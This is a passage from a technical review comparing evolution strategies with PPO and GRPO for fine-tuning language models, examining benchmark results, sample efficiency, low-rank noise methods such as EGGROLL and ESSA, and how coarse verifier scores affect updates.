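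$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y_1,y_2)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y_1,y_2)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x_2)\big)\Big]$$

The formula does not require differentiating R, and backpropagation can differentiate each log-probability in its own context. This also holds when 200 outputs share one score, but the variance grows because the set behaves like one long output.

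The extra noise comes from sampling, as the trivia score shows. Suppose a model's sampled answer to some question is right 60% of the time. "Yes" earns 2 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so it averages 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, while "no" always earns 1. Policy-gradient training should therefore favour "yes", but the average advantage is only 0.2, and the score for "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.98. A member that decodes greedily always gives the same answer to that question, so its score for "yes" is either always 2 or always 0.

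The experiments also show that policy gradients can improve this ability. Park and colleagues measured it with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory that compares how often the model claims to know the answer when it is right and when it is wrong. A model that makes this claim for 70% of its correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones has a d′ of about 0.9, while one that makes it equally often for both has a d′ of 0. The results for two Qwen2.5 models were as follows.

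| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1.02 |

GRPO produced most of the improvement that ES did, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that standard training methods can improve the ability. ES also did better on the larger model, where it raised trivia accuracy from 35.7% to 51.2%, while accuracy with GRPO was 35.0%. They tuned the KL coefficient for both baselines, but they used a simplified PPO without a value model, so the results may understate what PPO can do.

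Scores that read the model's internal state are a harder case for policy gradients. Qiu and colleagues propose fine-tuning on a model's own confidence, and they claim that reinforcement learning cannot do this because sampling tokens leaves the internal representations unchanged. If the score *r* depends on the weights directly as well as through the output, the gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big]$$

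The usual policy gradient leaves this term out, though a trainer can add it by backpropagation if the score is differentiable. ES has an advantage when the score isn't differentiable, because it measures the total effect of a weight change on the score, including this term.

### Countdown and mathematics

Most of the evidence that ES can compete with policy gradients comes from the Countdown task. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 problems, tested them on 2,000 others, and allowed each method 3 million scored answers. They used the same ES settings for every model, but for PPO and GRPO they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient on each model and kept the best. The table gives the accuracies from the first version of the paper (2025).

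| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES scored higher on every model. Among the Qwen models, its lead rises from 14 points to 28 and then drops to 12 for the largest, rather than growing steadily with model size as we would expect from the argument about jagged scores.

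The second version of the paper added GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs in VERL, a widely used reinforcement-learning library. ES still scored higher on all seven models, but the baselines were stronger. The best baseline for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 32.5% to 43.8%, and for the 1.5-billion-weight model it more than doubled, from 14.8% to 31.0%. The new library presumably explains the increase, because the VERL runs were not tuned. They used the library's default settings for mathematical reasoning, and the four-way search covered only the older baselines.

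Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES on the harder problems of the MATH dataset (levels 3 to 5), using a verifier that checked only the final answer. They compared three ES checkpoints with three models that other groups had released. Across five benchmarks, the base model averaged 26.5% and the ES checkpoints between 45.6% and 48.3%. The released models averaged 40.8% for OpenReasoner-Zero (trained with PPO), 45.1% for SimpleRL-Zero (GRPO) and 49.6% for Oat-Zero (Dr. GRPO).

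ES is clearly in the same range, but this was not a controlled comparison. SimpleRL-Zero and Oat-Zero learned from MATH, whereas OpenReasoner-Zero learned from a custom dataset, and Qiu and colleagues warn that the differences reflect data as well as algorithms. The group also had no validation set, so it chose the ES checkpoints by their accuracy on the test benchmarks, which favoured ES, though the group describes this as standard practice. It picked one checkpoint for its high average and another for its result on MATH500, and the third came from a run that it stopped after 160 steps and continued for ten more at half the step size. Some of the individual results rest on very few problems. On AIME 2024, a contest set of 30 problems, the three checkpoints scored 20.0%, 33.3% and 20.0%, so the best solved four more problems than the other two.

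Qiu and colleagues also trained models with ES on ARC-AGI puzzles and small Sudoku grids. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI and from about 2% to nearly 70% on Sudoku. They ran no policy-gradient baseline on either task, so these results show only that ES can learn them.

### Results from other groups

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley reported a different ranking in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026). They compared Qiu and colleagues' ES implementation with GRPO in VERL on two small models and four tasks, training on 200 examples per task. ES used a population of 30, and GRPO sampled 30 outputs per problem. The table shows the highest validation accuracy in percent.

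| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO leads in seven of the eight comparisons. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO on both models, which fits most of the table but not Countdown on the Llama model, where the gap is 22 points.

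*ESSAM* also puts plain ES slightly behind on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Averaged over several models, standard ES reaches 75.97%, PPO 77.72% and GRPO 78.34%. The paper criticises Qiu and colleagues for training on only 200 examples, always as a single batch, and instead uses the standard training set in shuffled mini-batches. Its own variant of ES first moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, estimates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where nearby weights also score well. The variant averages 78.27%, level with GRPO, but its basic version evaluates two populations per iteration. Because *ESSAM* proposes a replacement for standard ES, its authors had some reason to accept a weak result for the standard method.

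Hoy and colleagues found that ES matched or beat GRPO on a newer and larger model, Qwen3-4B. They tested Countdown, mathematics, multiple-choice chemistry questions and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. They used 200 training problems per task and tried three noise scales for ES and four learning rates for GRPO.

| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
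| None | 20.5% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 83.7% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 68.8% | 74.9% | 86.6% |
| ES, 100 iterations | 75.1% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 87.2% |
| ES, 300 iterations | 78.6% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 88.1% |

After 300 iterations, ES leads on all four tasks. After 100, it leads on three but trails by almost 7 points in chemistry. Some of these margins are too small to mean much. With 2,000 test questions, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about one point, so the 0.6-point lead on Countdown after 100 iterations could be chance. The mathematics test has only 500 problems, so its standard error is about two points. In a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES iterations each. Just after training on each task, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on it.

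The lower rollout variance of ES suggests that it should give more consistent results, and the same paper has some evidence on this. Over three random seeds, Countdown accuracy after training was 74.5% for ES, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and 69.2% for GRPO, with a standard deviation of 4.9. But the GRPO runs also varied more before training, when both methods started from the same model. The untrained model's mathematics accuracy was 66.2% in the GRPO runs, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and 61.4% in the ES runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. At least some of the spread must therefore come from the evaluation, and the comparison can't show how much comes from training.

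### One model, one task, two rankings

The results conflict most clearly for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues report that ES beat GRPO by 6.3 points, while Abdi and colleagues report GRPO ahead by 3.4, although both groups ran essentially the same ES code with the same hyperparameters.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ES accuracy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Best policy-gradient accuracy | 31.0% | 56.4% |
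| Training problems | 200 | 200 |
| ES population, σ and α | 30, 0.001, 0.0005 | 30, 0.001, 0.0005 |
| Changes to ES | none | Qwen chat template; 16-bit format fp16 |
| Policy-gradient software | TinyZero, GRPO-Zero and VERL | VERL |
| Outputs per problem in VERL | 8 | 30 |
| Policy-gradient tuning | four-way search, but defaults in VERL | one setting for all tasks |
| Accuracy reported | after a fixed budget | highest during training |

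ES scored 15.7 points higher in one paper than in the other, so the two groups can't have measured quite the same thing. Abdi and colleagues wrapped the prompt in Qwen's chat template, the format the model had learned to converse in. They report that this helped ES on this model and task but made almost no difference elsewhere. The untrained model's accuracy was 0.7% in the original set-up, so a better prompt had a lot of room to help.

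They also switched from bfloat16 to fp16, another 16-bit format, which they describe as an improvement on certain tasks. The switch suggests that the original code used bfloat16, though Qiu and colleagues do not specify the format in their paper. fp16 has three more significant binary digits, so neighbouring values are eight times closer together. For a weight of 0.02 at these settings, rounding would discard about 56% of the seed-by-seed contributions in fp16, compared with 99% in bfloat16. However, the Llama results suggest that the number format was not the main cause. Llama-3.2-1B also used fp16, and its ES accuracy was 15.2%, slightly below the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had found.

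The Llama results also show how much the baseline matters. ES performs about the same in both papers, but GRPO reaches 37.6% in one, while every policy-gradient method stays below 16.8% in the other. Several differences could explain this. Abdi and colleagues sampled 30 outputs per problem in VERL, while Qiu and colleagues sampled 8. Abdi and colleagues also split each batch of 200 problems into mini-batches of 32, which allows several updates per batch. The learning rate may also matter. Qiu and colleagues used 0.000001 in VERL, while Hoy and colleagues tried four rates on their own model and selected one ten times as high.

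How each paper chooses the result it reports probably matters less. Abdi and colleagues report the peak accuracy of each training run, which favours any method whose accuracy fluctuates, but they do this for both methods. Qiu and colleagues stop all methods at the same number of scored answers.

Together, the implementation changes moved the ES result by 16 points and the best policy-gradient result by 25, while the gap between the methods within either paper is no more than about 6. A lead that small can't be credited to the algorithm. Determining which method is better would take a single experiment with the same prompt and number format for both, a proper learning-rate search for GRPO, and several seeds. The current results suggest that full-parameter ES can get close to GRPO on verifier scores and sometimes exceed it, but they don't support a general ranking.

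### Sample efficiency

Qiu and colleagues listed sample efficiency among the advantages of ES over reinforcement learning in the abstract of their first version, but dropped the claim from the abstract of the second. Their evidence was the Countdown comparison, where every method scored 3 million answers and ES was ahead throughout training, so the claim depends on how strong the baselines in that comparison were. Abdi and colleagues scored about the same number of answers per iteration with both methods and found that ES needed a similar number of update steps to reach its peak on every task except Countdown.

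By contrast, ES used many more scored answers than GRPO in the runs that Hoy and colleagues report. GRPO took about 80 steps per task, with 63 problems per step and 8 outputs per problem, or roughly 40,000 scored answers. ES scored 600,000 answers in 100 iterations and 1.8 million in 300. On Countdown, ES therefore needed about 15 times as many answers to reach 75.1% as GRPO needed to reach 74.5%. Learning from each answer takes less computation with ES because it needs no backward pass, but Hoy and colleagues estimate that the 100-iteration runs still took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO and the 300-iteration runs 11 times as much.

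The extra answers also complicate the finding that ES beats GRPO after 300 iterations. Hoy and colleagues report that GRPO had converged, which would mean that more samples could not have helped it. But they lowered GRPO's learning rate steadily during training, which flattens the curve at the end even if the model could still improve. With a longer schedule, GRPO might have matched ES.

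## Cheaper search and the cost of scoring

Each ES iteration runs every noisy copy of the model on a batch of prompts and scores every answer, so the computation required grows with the population. Qiu and colleagues tuned billions of weights with 30 copies, although classical results on optimisation without gradients suggest that the population would have to be enormous, because the number of evaluations needed grows with the number of parameters.

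### Why thirty members can be enough

Part of the explanation predates ES fine-tuning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why gradient training can adapt a model with hundreds of millions of weights from only hundreds or thousands of examples. Studies of intrinsic dimension write the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

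where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix and *z* is a short list of numbers. Training changes only *z*. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of *z* that works about as well as training every weight, and Aghajanyan and colleagues found it to be very low for common pretrained models. *Neural Thickets* supplies an extreme case: *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites work by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to just 13 parameters.

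A low intrinsic dimension doesn't by itself explain why ES works, because full-parameter ES also adds noise to the billions of weights that the task doesn't need, and that noise could do harm. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that it is mostly harmless because fine-tuning landscapes are low-dimensional in curvature, meaning that the score changes sharply in a few stiff directions and is almost flat in nearly all the others. They also propose that the number of stiff directions does not grow in proportion to the number of weights.

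If so, the population doesn't have to grow with the model either. Along any fixed direction in weight space, the component of the noise ε is a standard normal number, however many weights the model has. Each member's weights are therefore perturbed at the full noise scale σ along every stiff direction. The components along flat directions make the noise vector much longer but hardly change the score.

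The evidence for this is indirect. On three benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, Liang and colleagues found that small populations could still find perturbations that raised the score. They also found that with fixed settings, the training score often rises and then falls, under both GRPO and ES. Their toy model reproduces this pattern with 128 dimensions, of which 16 are stiff (curvature 1.0) and 112 are nearly flat (curvature 0.05). The stiff directions settle quickly, which raises the score, and then random movement builds up in the flat directions and lowers it. Larger populations reduce the noise and the decline.

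Liang and colleagues did not try to measure the full curvature of a real model, and their toy model shows only that a landscape of this shape is enough to produce a rise and fall. Two of the group work at Cognizant, whose AI Lab calls the result a hypothesis with supporting evidence in *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026). A month later, Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) presented it as a finding that larger models have a lower effective curvature dimension, but the preprint supports the more cautious wording.

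Small populations can also work when almost every member scores worse than the parent model. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sudoku and Countdown with the same N, σ and α as in the earlier Countdown runs, and also scored the unperturbed parent during training. Early on, a good share of the noisy copies beat the parent. Later almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. ES therefore cannot work simply by finding a better copy and moving towards it, and it can improve a model without the improving perturbations that Liang and colleagues looked for.

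This can happen in a quadratic model. Suppose the slope of the landscape makes members' scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, while curvature lowers every member's score by about 10 points. The best of 30 random draws lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so even the best member scores about 6 points below the parent. But because the 10-point loss is nearly the same for every member, subtracting the population mean removes nearly all of it, and the z-scores still rank members by the slope's effect on their scores.

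Moving the parent along the slope by α, which is half of σ, gains 1 point. The random part of the update is α/√N, or 0.00009 per weight, compared with 0.001 for a member's noise. Curvature losses grow with the square of the distance, so the update loses 1/120 of the 10 points, or 0.08. The parent's net gain is about 0.9 points, even though every member of the population scored worse than the parent.

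Losses are this uniform only if the curvature is spread over enough directions. With *k* equally stiff directions, the average loss is √(k/2) times its standard deviation, so an average loss of three standard deviations requires at least 18 such directions. Late in Sudoku training, Dailey and colleagues found members scoring multiple standard deviations below the parent. This finding is compatible with a small set of stiff directions, though probably not with only a handful.

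Averaging over the population also matters. On a linear landscape with 7 billion weights and 30 members, the averaged update contains about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement for each useful one, but it still moves about 2.7 times as far along the slope as a step of the same length towards the best member alone. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best member, the model improved, but more slowly than with the average. With the weight noise reduced to σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, more members beat the parent but training made much less progress, which they attribute to noise in the scores.

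*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. It argues that direct ES is ineffective and unstable on large models because the update is mostly irrelevant movement, and that the search space should therefore be small and contain task-relevant directions. But models of up to 8 billion weights did learn their tasks in full-parameter runs, so the irrelevant movement can't have done much harm there. The claim of instability has more support, given the rise and fall that Liang and colleagues observed.

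A population of thirty does not suit every score. Cho and Han describe a threshold population size below which almost no pair of evaluations gives a usable signal, and this threshold depends on how fine-grained the score is.

### Low-rank noise

GPUs are fastest when they fetch a weight matrix once and apply it to many inputs. Ordinary ES gives every member its own version of every matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each member adds 16.8 million numbers to generate or fetch. Small-population ES spreads this cost by having each member answer hundreds of prompts. EGGROLL, the method introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, makes the noise itself cheaper. For a matrix W with *m* rows and *n* columns, it draws two thin random matrices, A with *m* rows and B with *n* rows, each with *r* columns, and uses

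$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}AB^\top$$

With *r* = 1, each entry of E is the product of one number from A and one from B, so the layer above needs 8,192 random numbers per member. The program never has to build E, because for an input *x*

$$(W+\sigma E)\,x = Wx + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}A(B^\top x)$$

All members use the same W, so the GPU can process them in one batch, and each member's noise adds only two multiplications by thin matrices.

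The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, and each E has a rank of at most *r*. The update isn't limited to that rank, because it is a weighted sum over members. The smallest example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the left have rank 1, and their sum has rank 2. In general, the update has rank min(Nr, m, n), so 30 rank-one members give an update of rank 30, and 4,096 members can give one of full rank. Each iteration draws fresh noise, so even 30 members could build up a full-rank change in about 137 iterations.

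EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the throughput of plain batch inference. At large population sizes, it trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES. One experiment trained a small integer-only language model from scratch with a population of up to 1,048,576. The hundredfold speedup should not carry over to a population of 30 whose members each answer hundreds of prompts, because ordinary ES already reuses each matrix across many prompts in that setting.

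The paper's convergence theory covers the limit of very many weights, and it requires σ to shrink faster than 1/√d for the update to approach an ordinary gradient. Fine-tuning practice is different: Qiu and colleagues kept σ at 0.001 from half a billion weights to 8 billion. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, therefore worked out what low-rank noise costs at finite sizes. For a score that changes linearly with the weights, the sampling variance of the update is proportional to

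$$mn+1+\frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}$$

The last term is the extra variance due to low rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and *r* = 1, it adds 16,386 to 16,777,217, an increase of 0.098%. For a 16-by-16 block, the predicted increase is 25.7%, and Kaya and Hashemi measured 26.4% in an attention block of Qwen3-0.6B.

Low-rank noise also changes the average update, and a larger population can't correct this. Kaya and Hashemi constructed an objective on which rank-one noise pushes the weights away from a maximum. On quadratic objectives the average update is exact at every rank, and on other smooth objectives the leading error from low rank is proportional to σ²/r. In practice, rank 8 didn't reliably beat rank 1 on Countdown or GSM8K, and its iterations took 12% to 25% longer. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004, however, cut the average score by 70% to 100%.

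EGGROLL's released code uses mirrored sampling, so it evaluates each noise matrix twice. Kaya and Hashemi propose LOO-ROLL ("leave one out"), which evaluates each matrix once and subtracts the mean score of the other members from each member's score. If four members score 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50, the second member's advantage is 0.133, because the other three average 0.467. That is 4/3 of its distance from the ordinary mean, and the factor is the same for every member. After division by the standard deviation, LOO-ROLL therefore weights its members just as plain z-scored ES does. The experiments are useful mainly as a test of whether mirrored sampling justifies the second evaluation.

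For the same number of evaluations, LOO-ROLL can try twice as many noise matrices as EGGROLL, which cut the mean squared error of the update by about half. This barely affected accuracy, possibly because most of the error lies in directions that don't affect the score. At equal evaluations, 13 of the 14 comparisons showed no clear difference. LOO-ROLL's gain came from running more updates in the same time. On Qwen3-14B, it completed about 523 updates in the 29 hours that EGGROLL needed for 200, and reached 52.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 44.7% for EGGROLL. At equal time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 of the 14 comparisons, and EGGROLL was significantly better in none.

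### Searching a few thousand singular values

ESSA, the method of Korotyshova and colleagues, makes the search space smaller instead. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W = W₀ + BA, where B has *r* columns and A has *r* rows. Supervised training on example answers first gives A and B useful values. ESSA then applies singular value decomposition to each factor separately. Writing M for either one, this gives

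$$M = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The singular values, which are the diagonal entries of Σ, set how strongly each matching pair of columns in U and V contributes. ESSA freezes U and V and searches only over the singular values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and ESSA adapts four attention matrices in each, so at *r* = 8 the search covers 28 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 1,792 values.

CMA-ES is practical at this size because its covariance matrix has only 3.2 million entries. In each iteration, it draws a population of candidates from a Gaussian defined by a mean, an overall step size and this matrix. Each GPU rebuilds the adapter for its candidate, generates answers to a batch of prompts and scores them. CMA-ES then ranks the candidates, moves the mean towards the best ones, and reshapes the Gaussian to favour directions that have recently improved scores.

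The table gives the results with verifiers, averaged over five seeds. Each method ran on eight GPUs, for two hours on GSM8K (with Qwen2.5-7B) and four hours on IFEval (with Llama-3.1-8B). Online DPO trains the policy on pairs of its own outputs, one preferred and one rejected.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K answers scored | IFEval accuracy | IFEval answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start only | 72.3% | – | 45.1% | – |
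| Online DPO with LoRA | 81.8% | 401,408 | 55.9% | 602,112 |
| PPO with LoRA | 79.1% | 15,360 | 55.9% | 51,200 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 82.3% | 184,320 | 48.3% | 122,880 |
| ESSA | 86.7% | 489,600 | 55.5% | 1,764,000 |
| GRPO on all weights | 87.0% | 94,208 | 69.2% | 143,360 |

On GSM8K, ESSA nearly matches full GRPO while tuning less than a millionth as many parameters. On IFEval, it trails full GRPO by almost 14 points and only matches PPO, despite using 34 times as many scored answers as PPO. ESSA's lead over LoRA-GRPO on GSM8K also depends on the adapter's rank, which was 16 in these runs. At rank 8, LoRA-GRPO reached 84.7% and ESSA 85.3%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds, and each used about 200,000 scored answers.

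Korotyshova and colleagues then swapped CMA-ES for other gradient-free optimisers on the same singular values, with 96 candidates per step.

| Optimiser | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Plain ES | 89.3% | 73.6% |
| ARS (augmented random search) | 88.4% | 75.4% |
| Random search | 84.2% | 63.6% |
| MeZO | 82.6% | 47.2% |

Plain ES beat CMA-ES on both benchmarks, so ESSA doesn't depend on learning which numbers should vary together. The comparison somewhat favours the alternatives, because they had tuned step sizes while CMA-ES kept one initial setting throughout. CMA-ES was quicker at the start. After about 2,000 candidates on the harder mathematics task, its validation accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 70.2% for plain ES and 51.6% for ARS. Korotyshova and colleagues keep CMA-ES as a practical default because of this early speed.

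The supervised patterns help but are not essential. Starting from 77.7% on GSM8K, a 37-step search reached 83.8% with the patterns from supervised training and 82.3% with random ones. Random patterns therefore gave three quarters of the improvement, which fits the findings on intrinsic dimension. The search space may not have to be small. On Countdown, ESSA only matched full-parameter ES, which counts against the claim in *Hyper-ES* that direct ES is ineffective at this scale.

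Another control applied GRPO to the same singular values. It reached between 32.2% and 51.0% on MATH500, depending on the rank, compared with 72.3% for ESSA at rank 2. Korotyshova and colleagues conclude that population search is much more effective than gradients in this space, but their learning-rate sweep casts doubt on this. At every rank, the highest of the nine rates they tried worked best, so a higher one might have done better. Several runs at very low rates also ended at 0%, which may indicate a fault in the baseline, because a model that has barely changed should stay near its starting accuracy of about 40%.

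### Memory, communication and time

ESSA never runs backpropagation, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate results that a backward pass needs. It can also run on weights compressed to 4-bit integers (INT4). On Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 84.5% to 83.4%. At 4 bits, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take 36 gigabytes instead of 144, so each candidate fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, whereas LoRA-GRPO had to split the model across four. In that comparison, ESSA averaged 44.7% over six mathematics benchmarks and LoRA-GRPO averaged 44.5%. ESSA keeps the compressed weights fixed and changes only the adapter, so it avoids the rounding problem that Xu and colleagues had to solve to tune integer weights directly.

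As in full-parameter ES, machines exchange only seeds and scores, about a kilobyte per step for 128 candidates. LoRA-GRPO has to combine gradients across GPUs, but on 128 GPUs this took only 8.5% of the time for each step.

The largest claimed saving is in elapsed time. Korotyshova and colleagues measured how long each method took to bring Qwen2.5-32B to 83.5% on MATH500.

| GPUs | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO | Ratio |
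|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206 min | 394 min | 1.9 |
| 32 | 111 min | 210 min | 1.9 |
| 64 | 31 min | 178 min | 5.8 |
| 128 | 20 min | 153 min | 7.8 |

LoRA-GRPO used a fixed batch of 512 prompts with eight responses each, regardless of the number of GPUs. On 128 GPUs, that leaves 32 responses per GPU, too few to use the hardware well. ESSA evaluated 128 population members on 256 prompts each. Both methods spent just under 190 seconds per step generating text, although ESSA produced eight times as many responses. Korotyshova and colleagues did not try larger GRPO batches at this scale, and they present the result as a measurement of this configuration rather than of LoRA-GRPO's best possible performance.

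Faster steps explain only a small part of the 7.8-fold gain. On 128 GPUs, the average step took 236 seconds with ESSA and 361 with LoRA-GRPO, a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the total times by these averages gives about 5 steps for ESSA and 25 for LoRA-GRPO. On 16 GPUs, the numbers of scored responses correspond to 19 steps for ESSA and 50 for LoRA-GRPO. Adding GPUs shouldn't change how many steps an algorithm needs, so the time to reach a fixed target evidently varies a good deal between runs. If ESSA took 19 steps and LoRA-GRPO took 50 at the 128-GPU speeds, the gain would be about fourfold.

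### How many answers have to be scored

ESSA is fast because it generates many responses in parallel, and each response must be scored. The table compares how many responses were scored in several of the runs.

| Run | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B, rank 8 | 201,600 | 204,800 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, 7B, rank 16 | 489,600 | 184,320 | 2.7 |
| IFEval, 8B | 1,764,000 | 122,880 | 14.4 |
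| MATH500, 32B, up to 83.5%, 16 GPUs | 622,592 | 204,800 | 3.0 |
| Advanced mathematics, 72B | 327,680 | 61,440 | 5.3 |
| HelpSteer2 (learned reward model), 8B, rank 8 | 144,000 | 163,840 | 0.9 |

Most of these runs stopped after a fixed time, so the counts show how many outputs each method scored in that time and don't measure sample efficiency. Only the 32-billion-parameter MATH500 runs stopped at the same accuracy, and there ESSA needed three times as many scores. The IFEval figure overstates what ESSA needed, because ESSA's validation accuracy levelled off about an hour into the four-hour run. Stopping then would have used roughly 440,000 scores, still 3.6 times LoRA-GRPO's total.

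In the mathematics runs these extra scores cost almost nothing. A script checked the answers, and this took 0.7 seconds of ESSA's 236-second step. A slower scorer would lengthen ESSA's step more than GRPO's, because ESSA scores 32,768 responses per step and LoRA-GRPO scores 4,096. Let *c* be the extra GPU-seconds needed to score one response, where a GPU-second is one GPU working for one second. On 128 GPUs, the step times in seconds become

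$$T_{\text{ESSA}} = 236 + \frac{32{,}768\,c}{128} = 236+256c, \qquad T_{\text{GRPO}} = 361+\frac{4{,}096\,c}{128} = 361+32c$$

The two are equal at *c* = 125/224, or about 0.56 GPU-seconds. Beyond that, an ESSA step takes longer than a GRPO step.

This calculation assumes that the same 128 GPUs do the scoring, share it evenly, and start only after generation has finished. It also assumes that a response takes the same time to score under either method and that both methods use the batch sizes above. Scoring would add less to the total time if the system scored early responses while still generating others.

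A reward model processes each response once, which takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token. If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, scoring 1,000 tokens of prompt and response takes 0.04 GPU-seconds with 8 billion weights and 0.35 with 70 billion. A judge that writes a critique is slower because it produces tokens one at a time. In ESSA, the 32-billion-parameter policy took 0.74 GPU-seconds to generate each response, so a judge of the same size that writes as much should take roughly the same amount of GPU time.

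| Scorer | Extra GPU-seconds per response | ESSA step | LoRA-GRPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that checks the answer | about 0 | 236 s | 361 s |
| Reward model, 8B | 0.04 | 246 s | 362 s |
| Reward model, 70B | 0.35 | 326 s | 372 s |
| Judge, 32B, critique as long as the answer | 0.74 | 426 s | 385 s |
| Judge, 32B, critique five times as long | 3.7 | 1,183 s | 479 s |

ESSA's steps are therefore still faster with a conventional reward model, even one with 70 billion weights, though responses of a few thousand tokens would reverse that. With a judge as large as the policy, ESSA's steps are already slower.

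Over a whole run, the break-even point is higher if ESSA also needs fewer steps. It rises to about 4 GPU-seconds per response with the step counts from the 16-GPU runs (19 for ESSA against 50), and to about 17 with those from the 128-GPU runs (5 against 25). ESSA would then be slightly ahead even with the judge that writes the long critique. As scoring takes still more compute, the comparison comes to depend on the total number of scored answers, which was three times higher for ESSA at equal accuracy on MATH500.

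Parallel hardware doesn't reduce the bill for a commercial judge that charges per call. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per judgement, the IFEval runs would have cost $1,764 for ESSA, $123 for LoRA-GRPO and $51 for PPO. Dropping mirrored pairs, as LOO-ROLL does, would not lower ESSA's bill, because CMA-ES already scores each candidate only once.

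## Coarse, noisy and faulty scores

The ES update depends on a member's outputs only through that member's score. With a pass/fail verifier and a batch of B prompts, the score is the share of prompts the member passes, so it can change only in steps of 1/B. On the 200 Countdown problems, two members either tie or differ by at least 0.005.

### Ties and lone successes

Coarse scores cause the most harm when the model fails almost everything. If all thirty members score 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0, and every z-score is 0/0. A computer evaluates this as "not a number", which would destroy the model if added to the weights. The weights stay unchanged if the denominator includes a small constant, as in *ESSAM*, which makes every z-score 0, or if an explicit check skips the step. Without either safeguard, a tie at a non-zero score can also corrupt the update, because rounding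 may put the computed mean slightly off the shared score. The standard deviation then equals that tiny error, so the z-scores are all +1 or all −1, and the weights move by a random step of the usual size.

A near-tie is harder to guard against. Suppose one member solves a single problem and the other 29 solve none. The successful member's z-score is √29, or about 5.4, and the others get −0.19 each, so the update consists almost entirely of that member's noise. The z-scores would be the same if that member had solved all 200 problems. If the success was a lucky guess, ES takes a full-sized step towards noise that didn't improve the model.

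Ties also occur in GRPO, but among the answers to one prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that groups in which every answer gets the same score are common even when the verifier is correct, and that DAPO, a GRPO variant, filters them out. An ES iteration is wasted only if every population member has the same total score over the whole batch.

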